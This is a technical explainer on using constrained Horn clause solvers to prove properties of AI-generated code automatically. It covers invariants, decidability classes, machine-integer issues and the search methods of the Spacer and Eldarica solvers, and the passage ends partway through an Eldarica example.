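# Constrained Horn clause solvers for verifying AI-written code: which proof obligations discharge automatically

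## From a program to Horn clauses

Constrained Horn clauses (CHCs) are logical formulas of a restricted shape that serve as an intermediate language for program verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has some property on every possible run. One tool translates the program and the property into clauses. A CHC solver then searches for definitions that make all the clauses true, and any such definitions amount to a proof. A proof about a loop needs a statement of what stays true from one iteration to the next. Programs rarely contain such statements, so many other proof tools require a person to write them, while a CHC solver searches for them automatically.

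AI coding systems now produce a great deal of code, most of it without any such statements. The practical question is which obligations on AI-written code a tool can prove by search when it receives only the code and the property. An obligation counts as discharged automatically only if no person or language model contributed an invariant, a lemma or a proof step.

### Obligations, invariants and SMT solvers

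A proof obligation is a logical statement that must hold for a program to have a stated property. Some obligations come from the programming language itself. For example, an array index must lie in bounds, a divisor must not be zero, and a signed addition must not overflow. Nobody has to write these run-time-error obligations down. Functional-correctness obligations concern what the code should compute, which somebody has to specify. The specification is usually a precondition, which must hold when a procedure starts, and a postcondition, which must hold when it returns. The proofs mostly establish partial correctness, meaning that the postcondition holds if the procedure returns, so a procedure that loops forever satisfies every postcondition.

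A small program is enough to show the whole method:

```
assume n >= 0
i = 0
s = 0
while i < n:
    s += 2
    i += 1
assert s == 2*n
```

The precondition is n ≥ 0, and the assertion at the end plays the part of the postcondition.

Without the loop there would be little to do. Rümmer (2025), in *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification*, describes the standard treatment of straight-line code: each assignment creates a fresh copy of the variable, so that s becomes s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and the program turns into a list of equations. If n were always 2, the obligation would read

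s₀ = 0 ∧ s₁ = s₀ + 2 ∧ s₂ = s₁ + 2 → s₂ = 4

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver decides formulas like this one over integers, arrays, machine words and other data types. It searches for values that make the left side true and the right side false, and if none exist, the obligation holds. But each iteration of the loop adds an equation, and n has no upper limit, so no single formula of this kind covers every run of the loop.

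An inductive invariant is a condition that is true when the loop starts and that every iteration preserves. To be useful, it must also imply the assertion when the loop ends. Rümmer calls these requirements initiation, consecution and sufficiency.

A condition can be true on every run and still be useless for induction. In the program above, s ≤ 2n holds every time execution reaches the top of the loop. But the state n = 1, i = 0, s = 2 also satisfies it, and the loop condition allows another iteration, which raises s to 4 and so above 2n. No real run reaches that state, but s ≤ 2n does not exclude it, so the induction step fails. Rümmer's example is a loop that computes Fibonacci numbers in two variables, a and b, where a ≥ 0 is always true but fails as an invariant for the same reason. Adding b ≥ 0 fixes this, because the next a is the current b. Finding the right condition to add is the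 hard part of verifying loops, just as finding the right induction hypothesis is in many mathematical proofs.

### The clauses

A constrained Horn clause is a sentence of the form

∀x̄. φ ∧ p₁(t̄₁) ∧ … ∧ pₖ(t̄ₖ) → H

Here the constraint φ is a formula over a background theory such as linear integer arithmetic (LIA), which covers the integers with addition, comparison and multiplication by constants. The symbols p₁ to pₖ are unknown predicates applied to terms of that theory; k may be zero, and the same predicate may occur more than once. The conclusion H is either a single unknown predicate or "false". The universal quantifier covers every variable in the clause. A set of clauses is satisfiable if the unknown predicates can be defined so that all the clauses are true, and such a set of definitions is a solution.

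The survey *Analysis and Transformation of Constrained Horn Clauses for Program Verification* (2021) traces these formulas to constraint logic programming, a style of programming from the 1980s in which a set of such clauses is a program to run. Verification researchers adopted the name "constrained Horn clauses" because they care much more about the clauses' solutions than about running them.

For the example, one unknown predicate Inv(n, i, s) stands for the missing invariant. There are three clauses:

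- **Start:** n ≥ 0 ∧ i = 0 ∧ s = 0 → Inv(n, i, s)
- **Step:** Inv(n, i, s) ∧ i < n ∧ i′ = i + 1 ∧ s′ = s + 2 → Inv(n, i′, s′)
- **Query:** Inv(n, i, s) ∧ i ≥ n ∧ s ≠ 2n → false

The clauses are initiation, consecution and sufficiency again, with the invariant left unknown. One solution is to define Inv(n, i, s) as s = 2i ∧ i ≤ n. A reader can check this by hand.

In the start clause, i and s are both 0, so s = 2i becomes 0 = 0, and i ≤ n becomes 0 ≤ n, which follows from the precondition. For the step clause, suppose s = 2i, i ≤ n and i < n. The new s is s + 2 = 2i + 2 = 2(i + 1), which is twice the new i. Since i and n are whole numbers, i < n implies i + 1 ≤ n. In the query clause, i ≤ n and i ≥ n imply i = n, so s = 2i = 2n, which contradicts s ≠ 2n. The premises cannot all be true, so the implication holds.

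The definition needs both s = 2i and i ≤ n. With s = 2i alone, the start and step clauses still hold, but the query clause fails. For example, n = 3, i = 5, s = 10 satisfies s = 2i and the exit condition, but the assertion requires s = 6. The bound i ≤ n appears in neither the program nor the assertion, so a solver must find it.

All of these clauses are linear, meaning that each has at most one unknown predicate among its premises. (The word has nothing to do with linear arithmetic.) A clause with two or more is nonlinear, and procedure calls are the usual source. Weiser, Esen and Rümmer (2026), in *Symbolic Execution of Constrained Horn Clauses*, explain why: at a call site one predicate describes the calling code and another the procedure it calls. A translator can copy a non-recursive procedure into its caller and so keep the clauses linear, but recursion rules that out. Rümmer's recursive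 Fibonacci function, which returns fib(n−1) + fib(n−2), produces the clause

n ≠ 0 ∧ n ≠ 1 ∧ pre(n) ∧ post(n−1, r) ∧ post(n−2, t) → post(n, r + t)

with three unknown predicates on the left. The predicate post is a procedure summary, a relation between inputs and outputs that holds for every call, and the solver has to find it just as it has to find a loop invariant.

### Safe, unsafe and unknown

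A solver can return "sat", which means the clauses have a solution and the program is safe. It can return "unsat", which means "false" follows from the clauses and the program is unsafe. It can also return "unknown" or run out of time.

An unsafe verdict comes with a derivation, a finite chain of clause applications that ends in "false". Without the precondition n ≥ 0, for example, the start clause yields Inv(−1, 0, 0), and the query clause then applies because 0 ≥ −1 and 0 ≠ −2. This derivation corresponds to a failing test that calls the code with n = −1. The loop body never executes, so s is 0, but the assertion requires −2. With nonlinear clauses, the derivation is a tree instead of a chain.

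A program is either safe or unsafe, so "unknown" describes only the solver and its time limit. Bjørner (2014) notes in his lecture slides, *Software Model Checking with Horn Clauses*, that a wrong assertion always has a finite counterexample. Still, the general problem is undecidable, so no solver can always avoid answering "unknown", even with a generous time limit. CHC-COMP, the annual competition for these solvers, allowed 1,800 seconds per task in 2025, according to Ernst and Morales (2025), in *CHC-COMP 2025 Report*. Even when the program is safe, there may be no solution for the solver to write down, because, as Rümmer notes, some sets of clauses are satisfiable although no formula of the background theory defines a suitable predicate.

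The example has an unsafe variant that shows how a real bug can end in a timeout. If s is a signed 32-bit integer, the language adds a run-time-error obligation that s + 2 never exceeds 2³¹ − 1:

Inv(n, i, s) ∧ i < n ∧ s + 2 > 2³¹ − 1 → false

The obligation fails for every n from 2³⁰ upwards, but the shortest derivation that shows this applies the step clause 2³⁰ − 1 (about a billion) times. A solver that explores one step at a time will not find the failure. With the stronger precondition 0 ≤ n < 2³⁰, the program is safe, and the solution is the earlier one with n < 2³⁰ added.

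A solution is itself a proof, which can be checked without trusting the search that produced it. As in the hand check above, one substitutes the definitions for the unknown predicates, then checks each clause separately with an SMT solver. In *CHC Model Validation with Proof Guarantees*, Otoni, Blicha and colleagues (2023) did this for three CHC solvers on 955 benchmark problems in linear integer arithmetic, which took 91,626 SMT queries. Most of the solutions passed, but some from Eldarica and Spacer, two of the most widely used CHC solvers, were invalid.

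The check is worth its cost, because a wrong "sat" certifies a broken program. Kaindlstorfer, Isychev and colleagues (2026), in *Interrogation Testing of CHC Solvers*, built a tool that generates clause sets with a known answer and compares that answer with the solver's. They found 21 bugs in five solvers, and eight of them were of this worst kind. One, in the solver Golem, came down to four clauses:

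- x < y → P(x, y)
- P(x, 1) → Q
- Q ∧ P(x, 7) ∧ x > y → R(y)
- R(3) → false

Golem wrongly returned "sat". P(0, 1) gives Q, then P(5, 7) gives R(3), and "false" follows, so no definitions of P, Q and R can satisfy all four clauses. Checking the solution would have exposed the error. Golem's developers fixed the bug quickly, and such checks are becoming easier to run. Becchi, Blicha and colleagues (2026) provide them through a Python interface in *PyCHC*, and found several more problems in versions of Eldarica, Golem and Spacer in their own runs on competition benchmarks.

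### Deductive verifiers and bounded model checkers

Two other families of tools reduce programs to logic and rely on SMT solvers, and people often report their results alongside those of Horn clause solvers.

A deductive verifier such as Dafny, Verus or GNATprove checks code against annotations that someone has written, including loop invariants. Bjørner's slides show how such a tool removes a loop that carries an annotation J. The tool asserts J where the loop begins, then discards the values of the variables, assumes only that J holds, and considers two cases. If the loop condition is true, the body runs once and J must hold again. If it is false, execution continues after the loop. The result is the start, step and query conditions of the previous example with J already filled in. No unknown predicate remains, so an SMT solver can check each condition separately. A second set of slides,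 *Software Verification with Satisfiability Modulo Theories* (Bjørner, 2014), calls this approach assertion checking and the Horn clause approach assertion inference. Dafny will reject the loop above if it is annotated with s = 2i, even though the program is correct, because the annotation is too weak, so a deductive verifier's success rate always depends partly on how well the annotations were written.

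Bounded model checking (BMC) needs no invariant. The tool unrolls the program k times and looks for a violation among the resulting states:

Init(x₀) ∧ Step(x₀, x₁) ∧ … ∧ Step(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) ∧ (Bad(x₀) ∨ … ∨ Bad(xₖ))

Here a satisfiable formula means a bug, the reverse of the CHC convention. Rümmer observes that if the formula is unsatisfiable, one cannot in general tell whether the program is safe or k was too small. In the running example, ten unrollings settle every n up to 10 but leave n = 11 open. If every loop has a small fixed limit, the unrolling can cover all runs and give a full proof.

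*LLM-Assisted Bi-Approximate CHC Solving* (Jiang, 2026) gives an example of a failure that a bounded search can miss. In a loop from the 2026 competition benchmarks, a variable x grows by two in each of the first 500 iterations and stays constant for the next 500, while a counter i grows by one throughout. The assertion fails when x and i both equal 1,000, so any search that stops before the thousandth iteration misses the failure. The program is also hard for a CHC solver because the derivation is just as long, but the solver will not report the program as safe merely because it stopped early.

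### Front ends and solvers

CHC-based verifiers come in two parts. The front end parses the source code, decides which obligations to generate and writes the clauses; the solver sees only the clauses and has no notion of what language they came from. Bjørner, McMillan and Rybalchenko (2012), in *Program Verification as SMT*, proposed Horn clauses as a common exchange format for this purpose, using an extension of SMT-LIB, the standard input language of SMT solvers. The present format, which CHC-COMP (2023) defines, is a restricted form of SMT-LIB. In it the running example looks like this:

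```
(set-logic HORN)
(declare-fun Inv (Int Int Int) Bool)
(assert (forall ((n Int) (i Int) (s Int))
  (=> (and (>= n 0) (= i 0) (= s 0)) (Inv n i s))))
(assert (forall ((n Int) (i Int) (s Int) (j Int) (t Int))
  (=> (and (Inv n i s) (< i n) (= j (+ i 1)) (= t (+ s 2)))
      (Inv n j t))))
(assert (forall ((n Int) (i Int) (s Int))
  (=> (and (Inv n i s) (>= i n) (not (= s (* 2 n)))) false)))
(check-sat)
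```

With this separation, one solver can work with many languages. SeaHorn and Korn handle C, and SeaHorn works on the intermediate code of the LLVM compiler framework. *Hornix* (Blicha, Kofroň and Glitta, 2026) describes a newer tool for C that also goes through LLVM. It can pass its clauses to Eldarica, Golem or Spacer, but so far it handles only integer programs. JayHorn translates Java, and RustHorn translates Rust. SolCMC handles Solidity, the main language of smart contracts on the Ethereum blockchain, and HornDroid analyses information flow in Android applications.

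The front end can also translate the program incorrectly, in which case a correct proof is about the wrong program and checking the solution does not reveal the error. For example, Int in the listing above represents mathematical integers, which never overflow. If s is a 32-bit signed integer in the compiled program and the front end did not generate an overflow obligation, the clauses are satisfiable and the solution passes every check, even though the program misbehaves for n = 2³⁰.

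Language coverage matters just as much for AI-written code, because a program cannot be translated into clauses without a front end for its language, however simple its loops are. Jiang lists tools for C, Java, Android, Rust and Solidity. The list, which Jiang does not claim is complete, does not include Python or JavaScript.

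## Which verification problems are decidable

Whether a CHC solver will return an answer depends on decidability, expressibility and practical success, which are often confused. A class of problems is decidable if some algorithm gives the right answer for every member, given enough time. For a single safe program, expressibility means that the solver's theory contains a formula for an invariant that proves the program safe. Practical success is measured by how often existing solvers finish within a time limit. A solver may prove a program from an undecidable class in a second, even though some decidable classes can be too hard to solve in practice.

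### Why no solver can always answer

CHC solving over the integers is undecidable, which can be shown using two-counter machines. A two-counter machine is a simple computer with a finite list of instructions and two counters, x and y, which hold non-negative integers. Each instruction either adds 1 to a counter and goes to the next instruction, or tests a counter. If the tested counter is zero, the machine jumps to one instruction; otherwise it subtracts 1 from the counter and jumps to another. Marvin Minsky showed in the 1960s that these machines can simulate any computer program, so no algorithm can determine for every machine whether it halts.

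Clauses can describe these machines directly. For each instruction q, let P_q(x, y) mean that the machine can arrive at q with those counter values. If instruction 1 adds 1 to x, instruction 2 tests x, and instruction 9 halts, the clauses include:

- **Start:** x = 0 ∧ y = 0 → P₁(x, y)
- **Add:** P₁(x, y) → P₂(x + 1, y)
- **Test, zero:** P₂(x, y) ∧ x = 0 → P₃(x, y)
- **Test, not zero:** P₂(x, y) ∧ x > 0 → P₄(x − 1, y)
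- **Halt:** P₉(x, y) → false

"False" follows from the clauses exactly when the machine halts, so a solver that always gave the right answer would solve the halting problem. Every clause is linear, and the arithmetic consists of adding 1, subtracting 1 and comparing with zero, so the verification problem remains undecidable even without recursive procedures or multiplication. Removing the zero tests makes it decidable, because this leaves a vector addition system. *The Complexity of Reachability Problems for Flat Counter Machines with Periodic Loops* (2013) lists these systems among several decidable classes and warns that their complexity is in general prohibitive.

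The difficulty lies entirely in proving that programs are safe. Every unsafe program has a finite counterexample, so an algorithm that lists all derivations will eventually find it. If the program is safe, the algorithm runs forever without confirming it.

### Safe programs without an expressible invariant

An algorithm can also list candidate invariants in LIA and use an SMT solver to check each one. If every safe program had an invariant in LIA, running this search alongside the search for unsafe executions would decide whether any given program is safe. The counter machines show that no algorithm can do this, so some safe programs have no invariant that LIA can express.

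In *Disjunctive Interpolants for Horn-Clause Verification (Extended Technical Report)*, Rümmer, Hojjat and Kuncak (2013) call clauses semantically solvable if some relations, meaning arbitrary sets of values, make them all true, and syntactically solvable if formulas of the theory can define such relations. A safe program always has a semantic solution, because the set of states its runs reach is one. A CHC solver that answers "sat" with a checkable solution needs a syntactic one.

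One loop is enough to see the difference:

```
assume n >= 0
i = 0
s = 0
while i < n:
    s += i
    i += 1
```

The invariant s ≥ 0 ∧ i ≥ 0 proves the assertion s ≥ 0, because adding a non-negative i to a non-negative s keeps both conditions true. The stronger assertion 2s = n(n − 1) is also correct, but neither it nor its natural invariant, 2s = i(i − 1) ∧ i ≤ n, can be written in LIA, which allows multiplication only by constants. A front end could switch to a theory with full multiplication, but there even checking a proposed invariant is undecidable in general.

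A linear assertion does not guarantee a linear invariant either. Suppose the program runs this loop, then runs an identical second loop with new variables j and t, and finally asserts s = t. The program is safe. Any invariant of the second loop that proves the assertion allows some set of pairs (n, s), with n ≥ 0, when j = 0 and t = 0. From each such pair the second loop ends with t = n(n − 1)/2, so s must have the same value for the assertion to hold. The invariant must also allow every pair that the first loop produces, so the allowed values of s are exactly 0, 1, 3, 6, 10 and so on. The gaps in this sequence keep growing, whereas any set of non-negative integers that LIA can define eventually repeats with a fixed period, so no LIA formula can be such an invariant.

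Rümmer and colleagues use a similar example, a program that runs two copies of multiplication by repeated addition and asserts that their results agree. In both examples, the difficulty comes from treating the two computations separately. If a translator ran the two loops in lockstep, the linear formula s = t ∧ i = j would be an invariant. Whether a suitable invariant can be expressed therefore depends on the encoding as well as on the program.

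Many tools look only for invariants of a particular shape, often a convex polyhedron, which is a conjunction of linear inequalities such as s ≤ 2i ∧ s ≥ 2i ∧ i ≤ n. *On the decidability of the existence of polyhedral invariants in transition systems* (2017) showed that an algorithm can decide whether a suitable polyhedron exists if the number of inequalities is fixed beforehand and the variables are rational. It also showed that the problem is undecidable when the number of inequalities is not limited, but the proof needed programs with polynomial conditions. *Completeness in static analysis by abstract interpretation, a personal point of view* (2022) reports a failed attempt to prove undecidability for linear programs, and raises the question of whether heuristics are unavoidable.

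*The existence of polyhedral invariants is undecidable for linear systems* (2026) proves that no algorithm can decide for every linear system whether a suitable polyhedral invariant exists, whether the variables are integer or rational. This holds even for deterministic programs with six variables. The proof turns a counter machine into a program that has a suitable polyhedral invariant exactly when the machine halts. A tool can still try one polyhedral invariant after another and will find a suitable one if it exists, but it cannot in general determine that none exists.

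*Solvable Tuple Patterns and Their Applications to Program Verification* (2025) considers clauses over words, which are finite sequences of symbols. Their satisfiability is undecidable, but an algorithm can decide whether they have a solution of one restricted form, the solvable tuple pattern. If they don't, the program may still be safe, because a solution of another form may exist.

### Programs without loops or recursion

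Decidable classes of verification problems differ widely in the time and memory they require, and complexity classes describe these requirements in the worst case. If safety is in co-NP, every unsafe program has a reasonably short counterexample that is quick to check, although finding it may take exponential time. A problem in PSPACE needs memory that grows only polynomially with the input size, but known algorithms may again need exponential time. If safety is in co-NEXPTIME, the counterexample itself may be exponentially long. A problem is complete for one of these classes if it belongs to the class and is as hard as anything in it.

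A set of clauses is recursion-free if no predicate depends on itself, directly or through others. Programs without loops or recursive calls produce such sets, and so does a loop with a fixed number of iterations once a tool has unrolled it. The clauses for the loops above are not recursion-free because Inv appears on both sides of the step clause.

To decide a recursion-free set, a tool replaces each predicate by its definitions until none is left, then hands the resulting formula to an SMT solver. The formula can be enormous. Consider a chain of procedures in which each calls the previous one twice:

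```
def f1(x): return f0(f0(x))
def f2(x): return f1(f1(x))
def f3(x): return f2(f2(x))
```

Continuing the pattern to f30 takes 30 lines, but calling f30 executes f0 about a billion times. Rümmer and colleagues use the same doubling to prove that the problem is co-NEXPTIME-complete over LIA. Their clauses encode one step of a Turing machine, with the tape stored as the binary digits of two integers, and n more clauses extend this to 2ⁿ steps. With only Boolean data, the problem is PSPACE-complete.

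The expense depends on how often clauses reuse a predicate. Rümmer, Hojjat and Kuncak (2013), in *The Relationship between Craig Interpolation and Recursion-Free Horn Clauses*, classify recursion-free clauses by shape:

| Shape | Condition | Typical program | Deciding safety over LIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | At most one unknown predicate among the premises of each clause | Branches, no procedure calls | in co-NP |
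| Body-disjoint | Each predicate occurs at most once among all premises | Each procedure has one call site | in co-NP |
| Head-disjoint | Each predicate is the conclusion of at most one clause | The doubling chain above | co-NEXPTIME-complete |
| Tree-like | Body-disjoint and head-disjoint | Straight-line code, one call site per procedure | in co-NP |
| Any recursion-free set | No predicate depends on itself | Any code without loops or recursion | co-NEXPTIME-complete |

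Linear clauses take less computation to solve because a counterexample follows a single path, even when the program has many. Body-disjoint clauses also take less, since the tool copies each definition only once.

For recursion-free clauses over LIA, if the expanded formula has no counterexample, there are LIA formulas for all the predicates that satisfy the clauses. This follows from Craig interpolation. When two formulas contradict each other, there is a third that follows from one, contradicts the other, and mentions only the variables they share. Rümmer adds that the solution needs no quantifiers if the clauses have none and the theory has quantifier-free interpolants.

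### Finite data

Verification remains decidable with loops and recursion if every variable has finitely many possible values. A solver can start with empty predicates and repeatedly add the combinations of values that the clauses require. There are finitely many combinations, so this process must stop, and the solver then checks the query clauses. This also works for recursive procedures, because a summary over k bits of input and k bits of output has at most 2²ᵏ entries. The resulting predicates can always be expressed, if only as a long list of values.

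For instance, checking that a loop never takes a lock it already holds requires one Boolean variable to record whether the lock is held, so there are only two values to consider at each program location. The program from the first section, which adds 2 to s in each of n iterations, also has finite data if n, i and s are 32-bit integers. But these variables have 2⁹⁶ combinations of values, about 8 × 10²⁸, so exhaustive search is infeasible. The same loop in Python is outside the class because Python's integers have no maximum size.

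### Loops with a closed form

For some loops over unbounded integers, a tool can calculate the effect of any number of iterations at once. In the loop that adds 2 to s, one iteration gives

n′ = n ∧ i < n ∧ i′ = i + 1 ∧ s′ = s + 2

and k iterations, for k ≥ 1, give

n′ = n ∧ i + k ≤ n ∧ i′ = i + k ∧ s′ = s + 2k

If k can be any positive integer, the second formula describes the loop's transitive closure, meaning everything that one or more iterations can do. The loop starts with i = s = 0, so after k iterations i = k and s = 2k. When the loop stops, k = n, so s = 2n follows without a search for an invariant.

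This works whenever octagonal constraints describe the loop body. These are conjunctions of inequalities ±a ± b ≤ c, where c is a constant and a and b are current or next values of variables. Difference constraints, of the form a − b ≤ c, are a special case, and the loop above needs only these. For example, s′ = s + 2 means s′ − s ≤ 2 and s − s′ ≤ −2. In the loop that adds i to s, s′ = s + i relates three values, so the method does not cover that loop, even for the easy assertion s ≥ 0.

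The program must also be flat, which *Deciding Conditional Termination* (2013) defines as having at most one cycle in each strongly connected part of the control-flow graph. This rules out nested loops, as well as loops containing an if-statement whose branches are separate paths through the loop body. Outside the cycles, the program may use any quantifier-free LIA formula. *The Complexity of Reachability Problems for Flat Counter Machines with Periodic Loops* proves that deciding whether a bad state is reachable is then NP-complete, so deciding safety is co-NP-complete. *Interprocedural Reachability for Flat Integer Programs* (2014) extends decidability to programs with procedures, with an upper bound of nondeterministic exponential time.

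The shortest counterexample to the overflow obligation from the first section takes about a billion steps. With the closed form, however, an SMT solver only has to find k and n such that k < n and 2k + 2 > 2³¹ − 1, for instance k = 2³⁰ − 1 and n = 2³⁰. The problem belongs to a decidable class, so a timeout on this program is due to the solver's method, not to undecidability.

### Programs over uninterpreted functions

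Mathur, Madhusudan and Viswanathan (2018), in *Decidable Verification of Uninterpreted Programs*, keep unbounded data and arbitrary loops but drop the meaning of the operations. In an uninterpreted program, we know only that a function gives equal outputs for equal inputs. The program is correct only if its assertion holds for every possible choice of functions. Checking this is undecidable in general, but it is decidable for coherent programs, in which every execution satisfies two conditions.

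The memoizing condition requires that when an execution recomputes a value, some variable still holds that value. The "early assumes" condition requires that when an execution takes a branch on which two variables are equal, every value it has already computed from either of them must still be in some variable. Both conditions treat values as the same if they are equal under the assumptions made so far.

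The following program, adapted from Mathur and colleagues, finds the node two places before z in a linked list:

```
assume x != z
y = next(x)
g = y              # added
assume y != z
y = next(y)
while y != z:
    x = next(x)
    g = y          # added
    y = next(y)
assert z == next(next(x))
```

Without the two marked lines, the program is not coherent because it computes next(x) for the original x, stores it in y, overwrites y, and then computes next(x) again in the loop. The extra variable g keeps the old value available, which makes the program coherent. A search through a list for a given key is coherent without any extra variables.

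The conditions let an algorithm check an execution from beginning to end while tracking only how the current variables are related. There are finitely many such relationships, so a finite automaton can check all executions together. Verification is PSPACE-complete, or EXPTIME-complete (exponential time) for programs with recursive functions. An algorithm can also decide whether a program is coherent, and whether adding k variables like g would make it coherent. Mathur and colleagues prove that verification is undecidable for programs that satisfy only one of the two conditions.

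A proof of this kind also applies to ordinary programs. *What's Decidable About Program Verification Modulo Axioms?* (2019) observes that a program that is correct for all interpretations is correct for any particular data, and examines what happens when axioms restrict the functions. But the method is of little use when correctness depends on arithmetic. It cannot prove s = 2n for the loop that adds 2 to s, because the plus sign might stand for any function.

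*Deciding Memory Safety for Single-Pass Heap-Manipulating Programs* (2019) applies the idea to programs that allocate, free and rearrange linked data. Memory safety here means that the program never follows a pointer to unallocated memory. This is decidable if the initial heap is a forest, so that structures neither share nodes nor contain cycles, and the program is "streaming-coherent", which roughly means that it passes over each structure once. A routine that walks a list and frees each node fits this pattern. A routine that counts the nodes and then starts again from the head doesn't fit, because the second walk recomputes pointers that the first has overwritten.

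### Mathematical and machine integers

A proof in LIA applies to integers of unlimited size. For the program that adds i to s, such a proof establishes s ≥ 0 for every n. In Java, where 32-bit addition wraps around from the largest value to the smallest, the assertion fails at n = 65,537. The sum should be 2,147,516,416, just above 2³¹ − 1, but the program ends with s = −2,147,450,880. In C, signed overflow is undefined behaviour, so the language guarantees nothing about the result.

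One remedy is to keep mathematical integers and add an obligation for each operation that it does not overflow. If a solver discharges them all, machine and mathematical arithmetic agree on every run, so the LIA proof also holds for machine integers. But these obligations can be harder to prove than the original assertion. Here the program must satisfy s + i ≤ 2³¹ − 1 in every iteration, so the solver needs an upper bound on s.

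With the precondition 0 ≤ n ≤ 46,341, the linear bounds s ≤ 46,340·i and 0 ≤ i ≤ n are enough to prove that the program doesn't overflow. The program still doesn't overflow for larger limits up to 65,536, but no bound of the form s ≤ c·i can prove this, because c must be at least as large as the last value the loop adds, which makes the bound about twice the true sum. A solver can divide the range of i into parts and bound s separately in each, but it needs more parts as the limit approaches 65,536.

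The other remedy is to use bit-vectors, which are fixed-length strings of bits with the same arithmetic as the machine. Clauses over bit-vectors model wraparound exactly, but a program may satisfy its assertion and still overflow in a way the programmer didn't intend. If a Java program adds 2 to s in each of n iterations and then asserts s == 2*n, the assertion holds even at n = 2³⁰, because both sides wrap around to the same negative number. Detecting this overflow requires a separate proof obligation.

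Bit-vectors are also harder for solvers, even though their finite range makes the problem decidable. Rappoport, Grumberg and Vizel (2026), in *Bit-Precise CHC Satisfiability Using Theory-Modular Reasoning*, attribute this to CHC solvers having more difficulty generalising from particular states to an invariant. One of their test programs counts a up from 0 and b down from 0 in a loop that runs x times, for a positive x. It then asserts that the bitwise exclusive-or of a and b is negative, meaning that they have opposite signs. In two hours, the solver Spacer could prove this only for integers of at most 9 bits.

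Translating the bit-vectors into integers, with a modulo operation to imitate wraparound, made this program even harder, and Spacer solved it only for widths up to 3 bits. The translation turns the exclusive-or into a complicated expression with many divisions and remainders. Rappoport and colleagues therefore built Mosaic, a tool that splits the clauses. It treats those with only arithmetic as integer problems, leaves those with bitwise operations as bit-vector problems, and passes information between the two. It also omits the modulo operation where overflow is impossible. Mosaic solved the example almost instantly for widths up to 62 bits.

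The full test set has 11 small programs, which Rappoport and colleagues chose to show the benefits of their method. Spacer with bit-vectors reached widths of only 6 to 9 bits on them, while an ordinary C integer has 32. Mosaic passed 32 bits on three programs and stopped at 11 or fewer on the other eight. These programs rely on bitwise tricks, so the widths are weak evidence of how the solvers handle ordinary loops. The competition results are better evidence for those.

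## How solvers find loop invariants

The loop that adds 2 to s in each of n iterations needs the invariant s = 2i ∧ i ≤ n. There are far too many possible formulas to test one by one, so most CHC solvers prove that short runs are safe, extract a reason from that proof, and test whether the same reason covers longer runs. These solvers differ mainly in how they extract the reason, and this determines which loops they can handle.

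A bad state here is one in which the loop has ended and the assertion fails. For this loop, that means i ≥ n and s ≠ 2n, so either s > 2n or s < 2n.

### Spacer: blocking bad states step by step

Spacer is the CHC engine inside the SMT solver Z3. It uses property-directed reachability, also called IC3. Spacer keeps a sequence of formulas F₀, F₁, F₂ and so on, called frames. F₀ describes the start states exactly. Each later frame Fₖ is true of every state the loop can reach in at most k iterations, and usually of many states it can't reach. A frame is a list of lemmas, and an empty list allows every state.

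*Global Guidance for Local Generalization in Model Checking* (V K, Chen and colleagues, 2020) presents the algorithm as a short set of rules. Spacer picks a target, a set of bad states that the last frame still allows, and looks for states in the previous frame that lead to it in one step. If it finds some, they become the next target. If it finds none, it learns a lemma that excludes the current target. A chain of targets that goes back to a start state is a real counterexample.

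One possible run on the example goes like this:

1. F₀ allows only i = 0 and s = 0. The loop can end there only if n = 0, and then the assertion holds, so F₀ has no bad states.
2. F₁ is empty and allows bad states, but no run reaches them within one iteration. Spacer learns s ≤ 2n, which excludes the ones where s is too large. It also learns s ≥ 2i, which excludes the ones where s is too small, because i ≥ n in every bad state.
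3. Spacer now tries to push both lemmas into F₂ by testing whether an iteration preserves them. The lemma s ≥ 2i passes. The lemma s ≤ 2n fails, as in the first section, on the state n = 1, i = 0, s = 2.
4. F₂ therefore allows bad states with s > 2n. The states one step before them satisfy i = n − 1 ∧ s > 2n − 2, and this is the new target. No run reaches it within one iteration, and Spacer excludes it from F₁ with the lemma s ≤ 2i.
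5. With that lemma in place, an iteration from F₁ preserves all three lemmas, so Spacer pushes them into F₂. F₁ and F₂ now agree, which means that F₁ is an inductive invariant.

The three lemmas amount to s = 2i ∧ s ≤ 2n, which is equivalent to s = 2i ∧ i ≤ n, so Spacer found the bound on i without searching for it directly.

The lemma chosen in step 4 can determine whether Spacer finishes. The lemma "if i = n − 1, then s ≤ 2n − 2" would also have excluded the target, but the next target would then be i = n − 2 ∧ s > 2n − 4, followed by i = n − 3 ∧ s > 2n − 6, and Spacer could keep adding true lemmas forever. The single lemma s ≤ 2i implies all of them. Spacer tries to find such general lemmas by dropping unneeded parts of a formula and by interpolation, but it bases each choice on a single step of the loop.

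V K and colleagues give three small loops on which this fails. In one, four counters start at zero, and each iteration adds 1 either to both a and b or to both c and d. The assertion is that a ≤ c implies b ≤ d. Spacer learns "if a − c ≤ k, then b − d ≤ k" for one value of k after another but never finds b − d ≤ a − c.

The second loop is essentially the one from the previous section that adds i to s, with the easy assertion s ≥ 0. The bad states are s < 0. The states that lead to them in one iteration satisfy s + i < 0, those that do so in two satisfy s + 2i < −1, and those that do so in three satisfy s + 3i < −3. Spacer describes each of these regions as generally as it can, so the lemmas that exclude them grow more complicated, and it misses the simple fact i ≥ 0. In the third loop, a, b and c all grow by 1 and the assertion is that b = c whenever a ≥ 100. Spacer first proves that a is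 at most 1 after one iteration, at most 2 after two, and so on, and needs 100 rounds before it tries b = c.

A person looking at the list of lemmas would see the pattern in each case, so V K and colleagues added rules that compare lemmas with each other. One rule collects lemmas that differ only in their numbers and looks for a single lemma that implies them all. A second replaces a complicated target with a simpler part of it, and a third drops a condition that Spacer has already excluded many times in slightly different ways. The resulting solver, GSpacer, did better than Spacer on the 2018 and 2019 competition benchmarks. Turning interpolation off hardly changed GSpacer's results but made Spacer's much worse.

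Spacer works well on loops whose invariant is a conjunction of a few inequalities, each of which can be found from a single step. It works poorly on deep counterexamples because each new frame covers only one more iteration. In the 32-bit version of the example, the overflow is 2³⁰ − 1 iterations away.

### Eldarica: predicates from spurious paths

Eldarica uses predicate abstraction. It keeps a list of predicates, such as s ≤ 2n, and records only which of them are true, not the values of the variables. A list of k predicates gives at most 2ᵏ abstract states per unknown predicate in the clauses, so a search through them always ends. If the search finds no path to "false", the program is safe. If it finds one, the path may be real, or it may exist only because the abstraction merged states that are distinct in the program, in which case it is called spurious.

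Suppose that the list contains s ≤ 2n and s ≥ 2i. Both are true at the start, but they are also true of n = 1, i = 0, s = 2. The abstract search therefore finds a path that runs the loop once and ends with s > 2n. Eldarica writes out the constraints on this path:

- **Start:** n ≥ 0 ∧ i₀ = 0 ∧ s₀ = 0
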